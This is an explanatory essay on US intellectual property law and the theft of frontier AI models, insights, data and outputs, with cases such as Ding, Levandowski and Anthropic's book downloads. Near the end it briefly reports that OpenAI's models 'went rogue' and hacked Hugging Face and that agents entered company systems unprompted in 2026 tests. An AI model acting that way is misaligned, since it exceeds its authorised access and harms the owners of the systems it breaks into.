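# Intellectual property law and the theft of AI models by rival companies

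## What can be taken from an AI developer, and which laws apply

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, make these models by processing huge collections of text and other data on specialised chips for months, which can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The result is a computer file that costs almost nothing to copy, and anyone with a copy can run the model. To keep control of the file, developers rely on both security and intellectual property law, which lets people and companies control the use of what they have invented, written or kept secret.

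A rival company has more use for a stolen model than almost any other thief, because it already has the chips to run the model and customers to sell it to. It could also lose investors and contracts if caught, and prosecutors could charge its managers. How much these risks deter it depends on what it wants to take and how, because no single law covers everything an AI developer would like to keep to itself.

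### What a rival might want

The obvious target is the model's weights, the numbers that it learned in training. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), Helen Toner, who leads a Georgetown University research centre on technology and security and used to sit on OpenAI's board, put the weights file of a leading model at several terabytes. American developers don't publish the size of their weights files, but an openly released model gives a rough check. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI put online in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up 1.56 terabytes, according to *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026). That fits on a portable drive, and a one-gigabit connection could move it in about three and a half hours. A security team could notice a transfer that large, but the size doesn't make theft impractical.

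Developers keep weights in data centres, on the servers used to train the model and run it for customers. A thief who steals the weights needs very little else. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, listed computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the design that the weights fit into. The thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights. The thief can then use the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring, modify it, or build on it.

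Source code, which includes the programs that train a model and those that turn it into a product, is much smaller. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the code of Claude Code, its programming assistant, as Axios reported in *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). A debugging file in a routine update pointed to an archive on the company's cloud storage, with nearly 2,000 files and 500,000 lines of code, and within hours people had copied it across the code-sharing site GitHub. At forty characters a line, that is around 20 megabytes, tens of thousands of times smaller than Kimi K3. A competitor reading the code could learn how Anthropic had built the tool and perhaps save some engineering time, but would still need its own model.

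Algorithmic insights, the unpublished methods and know-how that developers use to design and train models, are smaller still and arguably worth more. Toner noted that an insight often comes down to a few sentences, or even one. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), explains that stolen weights are a finished product that works at once, while a stolen insight can improve every model the taker trains from then on. The study's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that uses people's ratings of a model's answers to make it more helpful. Someone who stole this method before its inventors published it could have used it to improve any language model they later trained.

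Better algorithms account for a large part of progress in AI. Roughly every eight months between 2012 and 2023, they halved the computing power a language model needed to reach a given level of performance. But an insight is only useful to someone with the chips, data and engineers to act on it, which most thieves lack and a frontier developer's main competitors all have.

Insights are harder to guard than weights, according to the same study. From the second of RAND's five security levels upward, a developer keeps its weights only on servers, never on laptops, which removes whole categories of attack. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues doubt that anyone can do this with insights, which sit in code, documents, chat messages and people's memories, and can leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. The study lists 44 ways of obtaining them, and its experts judged some,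 including those involving former employees, feasible even for a lone amateur with a few days and $1,000. These ratings are the opinions of about twenty specialists, not counts of real incidents. The experts agreed on compartmentalisation as the remedy, which means dividing knowledge so that few people hold much of it. This hampers a research company, because its staff make progress by combining each other's ideas.

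Training data consists of trillions of words of text from the internet and elsewhere, plus examples that people have written for the purpose and ratings of model answers. RAND pointed out that much of it is not exclusive, because developers scrape it from public sources or buy it from suppliers. The part worth stealing is the carefully made data, and other companies hold some of it. In spring 2026 hackers took four terabytes from Mercor, a company that supplies training data to leading US developers. Whoever has that data must still pay to train a model, but Toner thought that much of it could probably help train advanced ones.

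Finally, a competitor can collect a model's outputs, the answers that the developer sells to customers. It can use them for distillation, which means training one model (the "student") on the outputs of another (the "teacher"). Originally, the student learned from the probabilities that the teacher assigned to each possible answer. Now developers more often train the student on the teacher's replies to questions, or have the teacher grade the student's outputs. Distillation is an ordinary technique, and Google uses it to make the cheaper Flash versions of its own large Gemini models. It can speed up or replace some stages of building a model, but according to Toner it can't produce a whole one.

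### Four ways of getting it

One way to steal this kind of information is to break in. In 2023 an attacker got into OpenAI's internal communication channels and took algorithmic insights, which were details in staff messages about how the company develops its technology. The Mercor theft was also a break-in.

An insider can also copy files. The best-documented case involves Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential AI Technology* (2026), trial evidence showed that Ding moved more than two thousand confidential pages from Google's network to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. Ding was meanwhile in talks to join one Chinese start-up and was founding another. The pages described the chips, networking and software of Google's AI data centres, not a model.

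A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. In August the judge let the theft counts stand but threw out all the espionage counts, finding too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that the Chinese government would benefit, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Ding has appealed, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

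A company can also gain a rival's knowledge by hiring its researchers. They can't memorise a trillion model weights, but they will remember which experiments worked. Toner told the senators that insights frequently travel between companies, and between countries, in this way.

The last route is to become a customer. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three Chinese developers (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax) had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The accounts used the same interface as other customers' accounts, so nobody had to get past the company's outer defences.

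To get a rival's weights, somebody has to break in or copy the file from inside, and it is hard to imagine an innocent version of either. Hiring the rival's staff or querying its model is of little use for this. Most of the legal uncertainty is about hiring and querying, because companies routinely recruit from competitors and try out their products.

### The laws, one by one

The rules that follow are those of the United States, where most of the companies named so far have their headquarters or their victims.

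Trade secret law comes closest to covering the whole list. In US federal law, the Economic Espionage Act of 1996 makes trade secret theft a crime, and the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets owners sue. Under both, almost any business, scientific or technical information can be a trade secret, however it is stored, if it meets two conditions. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and the information must have economic value because competitors don't know it and can't readily find it out by proper means.

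The law forbids misappropriation, which means acquiring a secret while knowing, or having reason to know, that someone obtained it by improper means, or disclosing or using it without consent when one has reason to know that it was obtained that way. A company can therefore become liable by using stolen files that a new recruit brings along, even if it never asked for them. A person who learns a secret by accident, and has reason to know that this is what happened, may not go on to use it unless they had already materially changed their position before finding out. This rule might apply to a rival that studied the Claude Code files, though Anthropic would first have to show that code already widely available on GitHub was still a secret.

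The owner can sue in federal court, and the Attorney General can ask for an injunction (a court order to stop). Prosecutors can bring charges if the taker meant to benefit someone other than the owner and knew that the owner would be harmed. Economic espionage also requires that the taker intended or knew that a foreign government would benefit, and the case against Ding failed on that requirement. A court can't use the 2016 act to stop someone from taking a job, and any conditions it places on the job must be based on evidence of threatened misappropriation, not merely on what the person knows.

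A good deal therefore depends on what counts as "improper means", which include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, espionage, and breaking a duty of secrecy or getting somebody else to break one. Congress expressly excluded "reverse engineering, independent derivation, or any other lawful means of acquisition". Reverse engineering is working out how a product works by studying it. A carmaker may buy a competitor's engine, take it apart and build something similar, provided that no patent prevents it. The usual justification is a comparison with patents. An inventor who takes out a patent has to publish the invention, and gets exclusive rights for a limited time in return. The owner of a trade secret publishes nothing and may keep the protection indefinitely, so the law prohibits only dishonest ways of learning it. If it also prohibited honest ways, inventors would have much less reason to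 patent anything. A customer who questions a model and studies its answers is rather like the carmaker, at least if the customer has not lied about who they are.

Copyright forbids copying, adapting or distributing someone's original expression without permission. It covers the wording of a program or document but not its ideas. Owners enforce it by suing or sending takedown notices to websites, and prosecutors can pursue wilful copying for profit. Gizchina's *Anthropic Accidentally Leaked Claude Code Source* (2026) reports that the notices Anthropic sent after the leak affected more than 8,100 GitHub repositories, including some legitimate copies of code the company had itself made public. Copyright also requires a human author, which makes it hard to claim for anything a machine produced.

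A patent gives its holder the right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention, including people who came up with it independently. Only the patent holder (or sometimes a licensee) can enforce it, and infringement isn't a crime. Getting a patent requires publishing the invention, so a developer that wants to hide a training method from its competitors is unlikely to want one. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, noted that frontier developers haven't tried to argue that distillation infringes their patents.

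Contract law enforces promises only against those who made them. Employees promise to keep the developer's secrets, and customers accept terms of use that usually forbid them to train competing models on the outputs. The developer can sue for breach or close a customer's account. It has no contract claim against a stranger who obtains the outputs second-hand, and a breach of contract is not in itself a crime.

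The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a computer misuse law, forbids accessing a computer without authorisation or going beyond the access one has. Both prosecutors and victims can bring cases under it. The act plainly covers a break-in, but in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) the Supreme Court read it as a rule about which parts of a system a person may enter, whatever their purpose. Breaking a website's terms therefore generally does not violate the act, as Sokhansanj explained, although using false accounts to get around a ban might. The same reading makes the act a weak tool against an employee who copies files that the employer had allowed them to open, so trade secret law is the main protection against that sort of insider.

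### Which law covers which asset

"Settled" in the table means that a statute or established case law gives a fairly clear answer, even if no court has yet applied it to a frontier model. The entries for outputs are marked "disputed" because commentators disagree. Sokhansanj thinks a trade secret claim over distillation is very unlikely to succeed, because anyone with an account can see ordinary outputs. Toner allowed that recreating a competitor's training data through distillation could count as acquiring a trade secret by improper means.

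| Asset | Trade secret | Copyright | Patent | Contract | Computer misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Settled: the definition fits a file that its owner keeps secret | Disputed: a training process, not a person, set the numbers | Settled: no, a patent covers inventions, not a file of numbers | Settled: binds staff and partners who promised secrecy | Settled for a break-in; doubtful for an insider with access |
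| Source code | Settled: yes, while it stays secret | Settled: yes for code that people wrote; disputed for code that AI wrote | Disputed: at most the method that the code carries out | Settled: as for weights | Settled for a break-in; doubtful for an insider with access |
| Algorithmic insights | Settled for a specific secret method; disputed where it shades into a researcher's general skill | Settled: no, beyond the wording of a document | Disputed: possible if the developer publishes, but abstract ideas don't qualify | Settled for promises of secrecy; disputed for bans on joining a competitor | Settled: no, if the knowledge leaves in someone's head |
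| Training data | Settled for private, curated sets; no for public text | Disputed: others often own the text, and the developer at most its selection | Settled: no | Settled: binds suppliers and staff who promised secrecy | Settled for a break-in |
| Outputs | Disputed: customers can see them, but some gain access by deception | Settled: no, without enough human authorship | Settled: no | Settled: training a competitor on them breaches the usual terms | Disputed: a plain breach of terms is generally not enough, but evading a ban may be |

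## The view that law and reputation keep respectable firms from stealing models

On this view, established companies won't steal a rival's weights, because there is hardly any innocent way to get hold of them. A respectable firm has assets, investors, customers and named managers, and could lose all of these if a theft came out. It also has honest ways of getting much of what it would gain. The argument applies to domestic firms, which the victim's own courts and prosecutors can reach, and not to spies or criminals.

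### When stealing would pay

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an economist's essay that first appeared in 1968, treated breaking the law as a choice like any other. People commit an offence if they expect to get more out of it than they would from the best lawful use of their time and money. They needn't have unusual motives, only different costs and benefits from everyone else. Becker wrote the offender's expected utility (roughly, how well off they expect to be) as

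EU = p U(Y − f) + (1 − p) U(Y)

where Y is the income from the offence, f is the punishment converted into money, p is the probability of conviction, and U turns money into utility.

For a company that cares only about money, this becomes simple arithmetic. Let G be what the company gains by stealing, over and above what the lawful route would bring. Let p be the chance that somebody catches it and proves it liable, and L the further loss it then suffers, on top of giving up the gain. With probability 1 − p the company keeps G. With probability p it ends up worse off by L than if it had stayed honest. Stealing pays on average when

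(1 − p) G − p L > 0, or equivalently p < G / (G + L).

In Becker's notation, Y is G and the punishment f is G + L.

In a hypothetical case, a company would gain $2 billion from stealing a model if the theft went undetected and lose $20 billion if caught. It can expect to profit if its chance of getting caught is below 2/22, or about 9%. At a 5% chance, its expected profit is $0.9 billion, while at 20% its expected loss is $2.4 billion. The threshold depends only on the ratio of loss to gain, so either doubling the loss or halving the gain would lower it to just under 5%. A start-up with the same potential gain but only $500 million to lose can expect to profit unless its chance of getting caught is above 80%, which is why the argument is restricted to companies with a lot to lose.

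Attitudes to risk change the threshold. Risk-averse people will turn down some thefts that would be profitable on average, and Becker showed that they respond more to an increase in the punishment than to an equal percentage increase in the chance of conviction. This seems relevant to managers. Shareholders can reduce their risk by investing in many companies, but a manager who approves a theft can't reduce the risk of prison that way, and would personally receive only a small share of G.

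### Why an established company would do badly out of it

One argument for a high p is that the company's own staff could report the theft. To use a rival's weights, the company would need engineers to adapt its software to an unfamiliar architecture and managers to allocate chips. Its researchers would wonder about a model that none of them had trained. Suppose that each person who knows has a 1% chance of reporting the theft, independently of the others, and that a report always leads to proof. If ten people know, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%, which is above the threshold in the example. If fifty know, it is about 39%. The 1% is a guess, and many reports don't lead to proof. But AI researchers often move between companies, so some of those who know may end up working for the victim.

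Outsiders could also discover the theft. Training a model leaves records of months of chip use, electricity bills and invoices. An auditor or prospective investor might notice that a model has no such history, and a cloud supplier that rents out the chips has its own records. Once the company sells access to the model, the victim can open an account and examine it. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short post about the motives of possible thieves, Banerjee suggested that a developer could train its model to react to a secret passphrase and then try the phrase on a suspicious product.

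The loss L could be much larger than any fine. A judge could order the company to stop using the model, which might also mean withdrawing any products built on it. Business customers would have to find another supplier, and some, especially governments, might never return. Researchers could easily leave for other employers.

G counts only what theft adds to the lawful alternatives, which are good. A company can hire its rival's researchers, as long as they don't take the rival's files with them. It can negotiate a licence, or pay for access if it only needs a good model inside its own product. It can also start from an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published for anyone to download. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than a hundred experts, puts the best closed models less than a year ahead of the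 best open-weight ones on prominent tests. So theft puts a company at most about a year ahead of where a free download would, and a company that already has its own frontier model gains less than that.

A theft would also save the hundreds of millions of dollars that a leading model costs to develop, but that is well short of the $2 billion in the example. The stolen model would have to earn the thief a lot of extra business to make up the difference. The theft would not help much with the next model, because the thief could learn the architecture from the weights but little else about how the developer produced them, as Banerjee noted.

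These points about staff, auditors, suppliers and customers are based on reasoning rather than empirical findings. Nobody has measured p for the theft of a frontier model, and probably nobody can, because there is no confirmed case to study.

### Who holds this view

Published support for the argument comes in pieces, and each piece falls short of the whole.

Bengio and colleagues wrote that people who stole weights would not face the "reputational, legal, or commercial constraints" that legitimate developers face. This is close to the idea that respectable firms have a lot to lose. But Bengio and colleagues were describing how the constraints encourage developers to deploy their own models safely. They did not address there whether the constraints also stop developers from stealing each other's models.

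*China's AI Heist* (2026), Dunnmon's article in *Foreign Affairs*, discussed conduct closer to theft. It described industrial-scale distillation as something Chinese companies do and American ones cannot, because Americans are "constrained by contracts and legal norms". The contracts are the providers' terms of use. If American companies do avoid breaking these contracts, they should be even more reluctant to copy a rival's weights, which would almost certainly be a crime.

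How far these firms do hold back is open to question, though. According to *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), training on text generated by other models became a major line of research despite the bans. One of its examples is Alpaca, a small model that Stanford researchers made by querying ChatGPT and training an open-weight model from Meta on the replies. This suggests that people in the field don't always take the terms of use seriously, but it doesn't refute Dunnmon, because a university project isn't a commercial rival. A company's record on contracts may also be a poor guide to how it would treat a secret file of weights.

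Banerjee made the economic argument in a post and acknowledged writing it hastily. Banerjee argued that an attacker such as Russia couldn't make money by selling access to a stolen model, because it lacks the chips and scale to match OpenAI's prices. If the stolen model was unreleased, the victim could release it and undercut the attacker. Another state might pay more than $100 million for the weights, but Banerjee doubted that they would be worth much with open-weight models only a couple of months behind.

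All this concerns governments and has little to do with the law. The point about prices is also much weaker for a rival developer, which already has chips and customers. Banerjee made an exception for an unreleased model that speeds up AI research. A thief could use such a model internally and never sell it. That raises G in the inequality and lowers p, since no customer or competitor would be able to examine the stolen model.

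### The record so far

According to Bengio and colleagues, there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, and none of the 2026 incidents described below appears to be one. RAND did, however, count one case, arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. It cited press reports about a Meta language model in March 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in January 2024, and it blamed neither leak on a competitor.

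Thieves have taken things other than models. The intruder who read OpenAI's internal messages in 2023 took algorithmic insights, and the hackers who broke into Mercor in spring 2026 took training data. As far as is publicly known, neither was working for a rival developer. Linwei Ding, who copied files about Google's data centres, was founding a start-up in China at the time.

One case is still before the courts. In September 2026 OpenAI found a recording device wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a conference-room television, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). The company installed a camera, which filmed one of its engineers, Abdulrahman Alfozan, checking behind the screen. Police arrested Alfozan on 9 October. OpenAI said it had no sign that the engineer had improperly accessed weights, source code or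 customer data. Prosecutors have since alleged uploads to the file-storage service Dropbox and photographs of confidential files, according to Moon (2026), *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*.

Prosecutors also allege that a member of the Saudi royal family was recruiting Alfozan for an AI project, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Accused of Bugging Executive Conference Room Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026). Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to the only charge, intercepting oral communications, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) reports that the defence argued in November that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence of trade secret theft, and that prosecutors answered that the investigation isn't finished. If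 the recordings were meant for anyone, the allegations suggest a Saudi recipient rather than an American competitor.

*OpenAI says two of its models went rogue* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in July that two of its models had gone rogue and hacked Hugging Face, another American AI company, which hosts open-weight models. The threat of prison or a ruined reputation deters people who weigh the consequences beforehand, but by OpenAI's account, no person decided to carry out this hack.

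In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA said that six China-based developers had taken capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models through large-scale distillation, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Agencies that watch for foreign threats will mostly find foreign culprits. Still, this record contains no case of an established American developer deliberately stealing a competitor's secrets, as one would expect if the deterrent works.

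The absence of known thefts would also be unsurprising if law and reputation were rather poor deterrents, because few companies could use a frontier model and they have had only a few years to steal one. If ten such companies each had a 2% chance of stealing a rival's weights in any given year, there would be a 45% chance of four years passing without a theft. If only half of all thefts came to light, the chance of hearing about none would be 67%.

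A one-in-two chance of being caught may be too high an estimate. According to RAND, most well-resourced, long-running intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them, and many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public. That evidence concerns spying by states, but there is some older evidence about companies, from the small models inside phone apps. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2020) found that it was hard for suppliers to tell whether their models had been stolen, because they had no control over which devices ran them. The study found 60 cases of several different apps sharing one licence, which nobody would have known about if researchers hadn't gone through the apps. An app maker has little to lose and probably won't get caught, so the inequality would predict some cheating there.

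### What follows for security

Developers have to decide which attackers to defend against. RAND sorts attackers into five classes by the resources behind an operation, and defines its five security levels by what it takes to stop each class. The descriptions below follow *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario about very rapid AI progress.

| Class | Typical attackers | Budget | Duration |
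|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hobbyist hackers | Up to $1,000 | Several days |
| 2 | Individual professional hackers and capable groups | Up to $10,000 | Several weeks |
| 3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist groups, disgruntled employees, industrial espionage organisations | Up to $1 million | Several months |
| 4 | State-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies | Up to $10 million | A year |
| 5 | The most capable states, on their top priorities | Up to $1 billion | Several years |

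RAND puts industrial espionage in its third class, below anything a state does. This is odd on money alone, because a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model could easily pay for a class 4 operation. RAND also warned that the attackers it names are only examples and that resources define the class.

The deterrence argument supports leaving companies in their current class. A class 3 operation takes about ten people and a class 4 operation about a hundred. If each person has the same invented 1% chance of talking, the risk of exposure rises from about 10% to 63%. A company would also have to ask a hundred people to take part in a crime, whereas intelligence agencies can run operations of that size because their staff break no law of their own country and have sworn to keep quiet.

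Dean's estimates also bear on whether rivals have held back or tried and failed. Dean judged that in December 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic could reliably protect their weights from the first two classes of attacker but not from the third, industrial spies, mainly because so many employees worked with the weights. Google might have managed the third. "Reliably" means a 95% chance of defeating an attempt that lasts up to two months, so an industrial spy had a better than one-in-twenty chance against OpenAI or Anthropic. That is a small chance for a single attempt, but if rivals had tried repeatedly, one should have succeeded by now. So either they rarely tried or the victims never noticed. The estimate is one forecaster's, informed in part by anonymous polls of security professionals.

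Even a developer that fully trusts its rivals would save little on security, because industrial spies belong to the same class of attacker as crime syndicates and disgruntled employees, who have no corporate reputation to protect. Anthropic's early safety policy grouped attackers in much the same way. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) quotes the policy as requiring security strong enough that "non-state attackers are unlikely to be able to steal model weights" once models reached a certain level of capability. That requirement covers rival companies whether or not the law would have deterred them. Trust in rivals does save money at the next level, class 4, because a developer that believes in the deterrent can treat those defences as protection against foreign states alone and needn't build them earlier to keep out competitors.

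## The view that the deterrent is partial and could fail

There are three separate arguments for expecting companies to lose secrets to rivals, even if no established company would commit outright theft. Companies may avoid outright theft but take anything whose legal status is unclear. An employee may gain from stealing secrets even though the employer stands to lose. And a company in a race may value the lead more than anything a court could take from it. Lawsuits provide a fair amount of evidence on the first two arguments but almost none on the third.

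### Taking what the law leaves uncertain

The best evidence concerns books, which AI developers want as training data because many are well written. Some developers got theirs from shadow libraries, websites that offer pirated copies for free. Three authors sued Anthropic over this in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. The *Order on Fair Use* (2025), written by Judge William Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, describes what the company had done.

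In early 2021, within two months of Anthropic's founding, co-founder Ben Mann downloaded a collection of 196,640 books. That June, Mann took at least five million copies from a site called Library Genesis, and in July 2022 the company took at least two million more from another site. Anthropic knew that the copies were pirated. It could have bought the books, but preferred to avoid what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the "legal/practice/business slog".

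For legal reasons, Anthropic later became "not so gung ho" about training on pirated books, but it kept them. In 2024 it hired the former head of partnerships at Google's book-scanning project, who sent publishers an email or two about licences and then let the conversations lapse. The company instead spent many millions of dollars on printed books, which its contractors cut up and scanned.

Fair use is a rule in US copyright law that allows some copying without permission, especially when the copier makes something new. Alsup ruled that it covered training a model on the books and scanning the printed copies that Anthropic had bought, but not keeping a permanent library of pirated copies. He also doubted that anyone could justify downloading a book from a pirate site when they could have bought it, whatever they did with it afterwards.

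Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of 482,460 works, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). The official notice to authors said that a court could award between $200 and $150,000 per work, so the settlement was roughly 2% of the theoretical maximum of about $72 billion. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that several appeals against the settlement are pending.

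Meta also downloaded books from shadow libraries, after trying to license them from publishers and giving up because this was "more difficult than anticipated", according to the US Copyright Office's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*. Two days after Alsup's ruling, another judge of the same court held that Meta's training on the books was fair use. Law360's *Kadrey et al v. Meta Platforms, Inc* reports that the authors suing Meta can't appeal yet. They are still pursuing claims that Meta uploaded books to other people while downloading them, and AI Law Wiki's *Kadrey v Meta Platforms Inc* lists the next major hearing for February 2027.

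Having little to lose could explain Anthropic's downloads, but not Meta's. Anthropic was a few weeks old, with few assets and little reputation at stake, so the inequality from the previous section would predict some risk-taking. Meta was already one of the richest companies in the world. Both companies, however, had a respectable legal argument that training was fair use, and both won on that point. Neither would have had such an argument for copying a competitor's weights.

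The material taken was also authors' books, not rivals' models. Authors are scattered, and few could afford to sue a technology company alone, whereas a rival developer has staff lawyers and could sue as soon as it found out. But the books show that AI developers will knowingly take material without permission if they think the law might excuse it. The same reasoning would lead a developer to distil a rival's model rather than copy its weights.

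Customers can also copy what a supplier shows them. *Runlayer sues Rippling over an alleged MCP-gateway clone* (Stan, 2026) reports an allegation by the start-up Runlayer that it let the software company Rippling try its AI product for a year, and that Rippling then built "almost a 1 to 1 copy". If it's true, much will depend on what Rippling had promised and whether it learned anything an ordinary customer couldn't see.

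### Employees with reasons of their own

The argument for deterrence treats a company as a single decision-maker, but individual people steal the files, and they don't bear the company's losses. By the same inequality, if a person's own gain is g and their own loss is l, stealing benefits them on average when p < g / (g + l), regardless of the company's loss, L.

Suppose an engineer could earn an extra $10 million by bringing a former employer's files to a new job, and considers dismissal, fines and a possible prison term as bad as losing $10 million. The theft is worth the risk if the chance of getting caught is below 50%, compared with 9% for the company in the earlier example. If the new employer promises to cover half of the engineer's loss, the threshold rises to 67%. These numbers are invented, but Uber did make a promise of this kind.

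Anthony Levandowski was a leading engineer at Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project. Alsup (2017), in *Waymo LLC v. Uber Technologies, Inc. et al*, described how Levandowski downloaded more than 14,000 confidential files (9.7 gigabytes) in December 2015. Some concerned lidar, the laser sensors that self-driving cars use to detect their surroundings. He connected a portable storage device to his work laptop for about eight hours and wiped the laptop a few days later. In January he told a colleague that he planned to "replicate" Waymo's lidar technology at his own start-up, and resigned. Uber had already been talking to him while he worked at Waymo. It bought the start-up that August for about $680 million and put him in charge of its self-driving work.

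Alsup found that Uber "likely knew or at least should have known" that Levandowski had the files. Before the purchase, the company had commissioned a forensics firm to examine his files and devices. Uber's lawyers later acknowledged that people at Uber had seen the firm's report and knew he had taken proprietary information, according to Courthouse News. IndustryWeek reported that Uber had agreed in April 2016 to protect him against claims over "Pre-Signing Bad Acts", which included fraud. The agreement excluded later trade secret theft but, according to IPWatchdog's *The Most Dangerous Hire* (2017), covered his use of information he remembered unaided.

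Uber answered that searches had found none of the files on its servers and that it had developed its own lidar. This didn't reassure Alsup, because Levandowski could have kept the files on his own devices and consulted them there. A manager who came from Waymo had signed offer letters promising not to bring confidential information. Levandowski was the recruit who most needed such a precaution, but Uber produced no evidence that it had taken one with him.

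The case against Uber was weaker than the case against its engineer. Waymo had listed 121 trade secrets, but Alsup found that some didn't qualify and that Waymo had traced few of them into Uber's technology. Only eight remained by the trial, and the companies settled a few days into it, in February 2018. Waymo had earlier asked for at least $1 billion, an independent monitor and an apology (Carrier Management, 2018). Under the settlement, Uber gave Waymo 0.34% of its shares, worth about $245 million, and agreed not to use Waymo's confidential information, according to DW's *Uber and Waymo settle dispute* (2018). Uber's new chief executive expressed regret but denied that any trade secrets had reached the company.

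Levandowski pleaded guilty to one of 33 counts of trade secret theft and admitted that he had meant to benefit himself and Uber. In August 2020, Alsup sentenced him to 18 months in prison, a $95,000 fine and about $756,000 in restitution, and called the case the biggest trade secret crime he had ever seen, according to *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail* from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California. The judge postponed the prison term because of the pandemic, and President Donald Trump pardoned Levandowski in January 2021, before the term had started.

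By then Uber and Levandowski had fallen out over who should pay. In April 2018 Uber told him that it wouldn't have to cover any final award in a separate arbitration Google had brought against him. Uber argued that he had repeatedly assured the company he was bringing no confidential Google information. Whether or not that was a fair account, Uber's promise to cover him had been in place when he joined, when it could affect his decision.

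Levandowski took the files while still at Waymo. Uber did not order the theft, but it had good reason to suspect it and hired him anyway. Secrets may usually reach large companies this way. Managers don't need to ask for anything illegal if they want to hire someone badly enough not to look closely at what that person brings.

The case also bears on whether staff would expose a theft. In spring 2017 a former Uber employee, Richard Jacobs, sent the company a resignation email and then a 37-page letter from his lawyer, alleging destruction of evidence, hacking and corporate espionage, among other things. Uber reached a confidential settlement with him. Waymo and the judge learned of the letter only in November, after prosecutors wrote to the court, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Omnibus Order on Extent to Which Accusations re Uber's Litigation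 Misconduct* (2018). An insider's report may therefore go no further than the company's lawyers, at least for a while. When this one did come out, the judge postponed the trial so that Waymo could investigate.

Rippling, which Runlayer accuses of copying, is itself suing Deel, a rival seller of payroll and personnel software, for spying. Rippling alleges that Deel paid a Rippling employee in Ireland, Keith O'Brien, to pass on confidential business information. O'Brien said in a sworn statement that Deel's chief executive, Alex Bouaziz, had recruited him, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report carried by The Currency.

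Deel denies running a spy. It admits that O'Brien received about $6,000 in November 2024, but says this was a single payment for living expenses while he prepared to leave Rippling, according to Calcalist's *Fresh court documents show Deel admitted $6K payment, rejecting Rippling spy allegations*. Deel says the money went through a personal account at O'Brien's request, because he feared that his employer might be watching his finances. Rippling says the account was used to hide the money's source, and that there were further payments in cryptocurrency. Deel also says that most of the material O'Brien shared went unread and that none of it was sensitive. It argues that his testimony is unreliable because Rippling gave him financial incentives and legal protection for cooperating.

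The dispute is still going on. In February 2026 Judge Charles Breyer allowed Rippling's racketeering and trade secret claims to proceed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Rippling to Advance Corporate Espionage Suit Against Deel* (2026). The ruling means only that the alleged conduct, if it occurred, would be illegal. In September he refused to block O'Brien's testimony and sent Deel's most serious counterclaims to private arbitration, according to Stan's *Deel loses bid to bar key witness in Rippling spy case* (2026). The Justice Department has also opened a criminal investigation. Deel said it wasn't aware of one and would cooperate with the authorities, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins.

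If Rippling is right, the recruiter was Deel's chief executive, so the case can't be explained as an employee acting against the company's interests. It would be more direct evidence against the idea that respectable firms don't steal. Deel has plenty to lose, since it was recently valued at $17.3 billion and is preparing for a possible stock market listing. A chief executive's interests aren't identical to the shareholders', but that does little to defend a deterrent that is supposed to work mainly on people at the top.

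OpenAI, a frontier developer, has faced similar accusations. Apple sued it in July 2026, alleging that former Apple employees had stolen trade secrets for OpenAI's benefit, according to Tilo (2026), in *Apple sues OpenAI over alleged trade secret theft*. OpenAI countersued in November with its own trade secret claim, according to Human Resources Director's *OpenAI fires back at Apple with trade secrets countersuit* (2026). Lawsuits like these are weak evidence of theft. Companies also sue to slow down competitors, and in June a judge dismissed xAI's suit against OpenAI over recruits and source code.

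AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) can now act without the company's approval, as employees can. Besides the models that hacked Hugging Face, other agents entered companies' systems during tests in 2026 although nobody had told them to, and the threat of prison doesn't deter any of these agents.

### When the lead is worth more than the penalty

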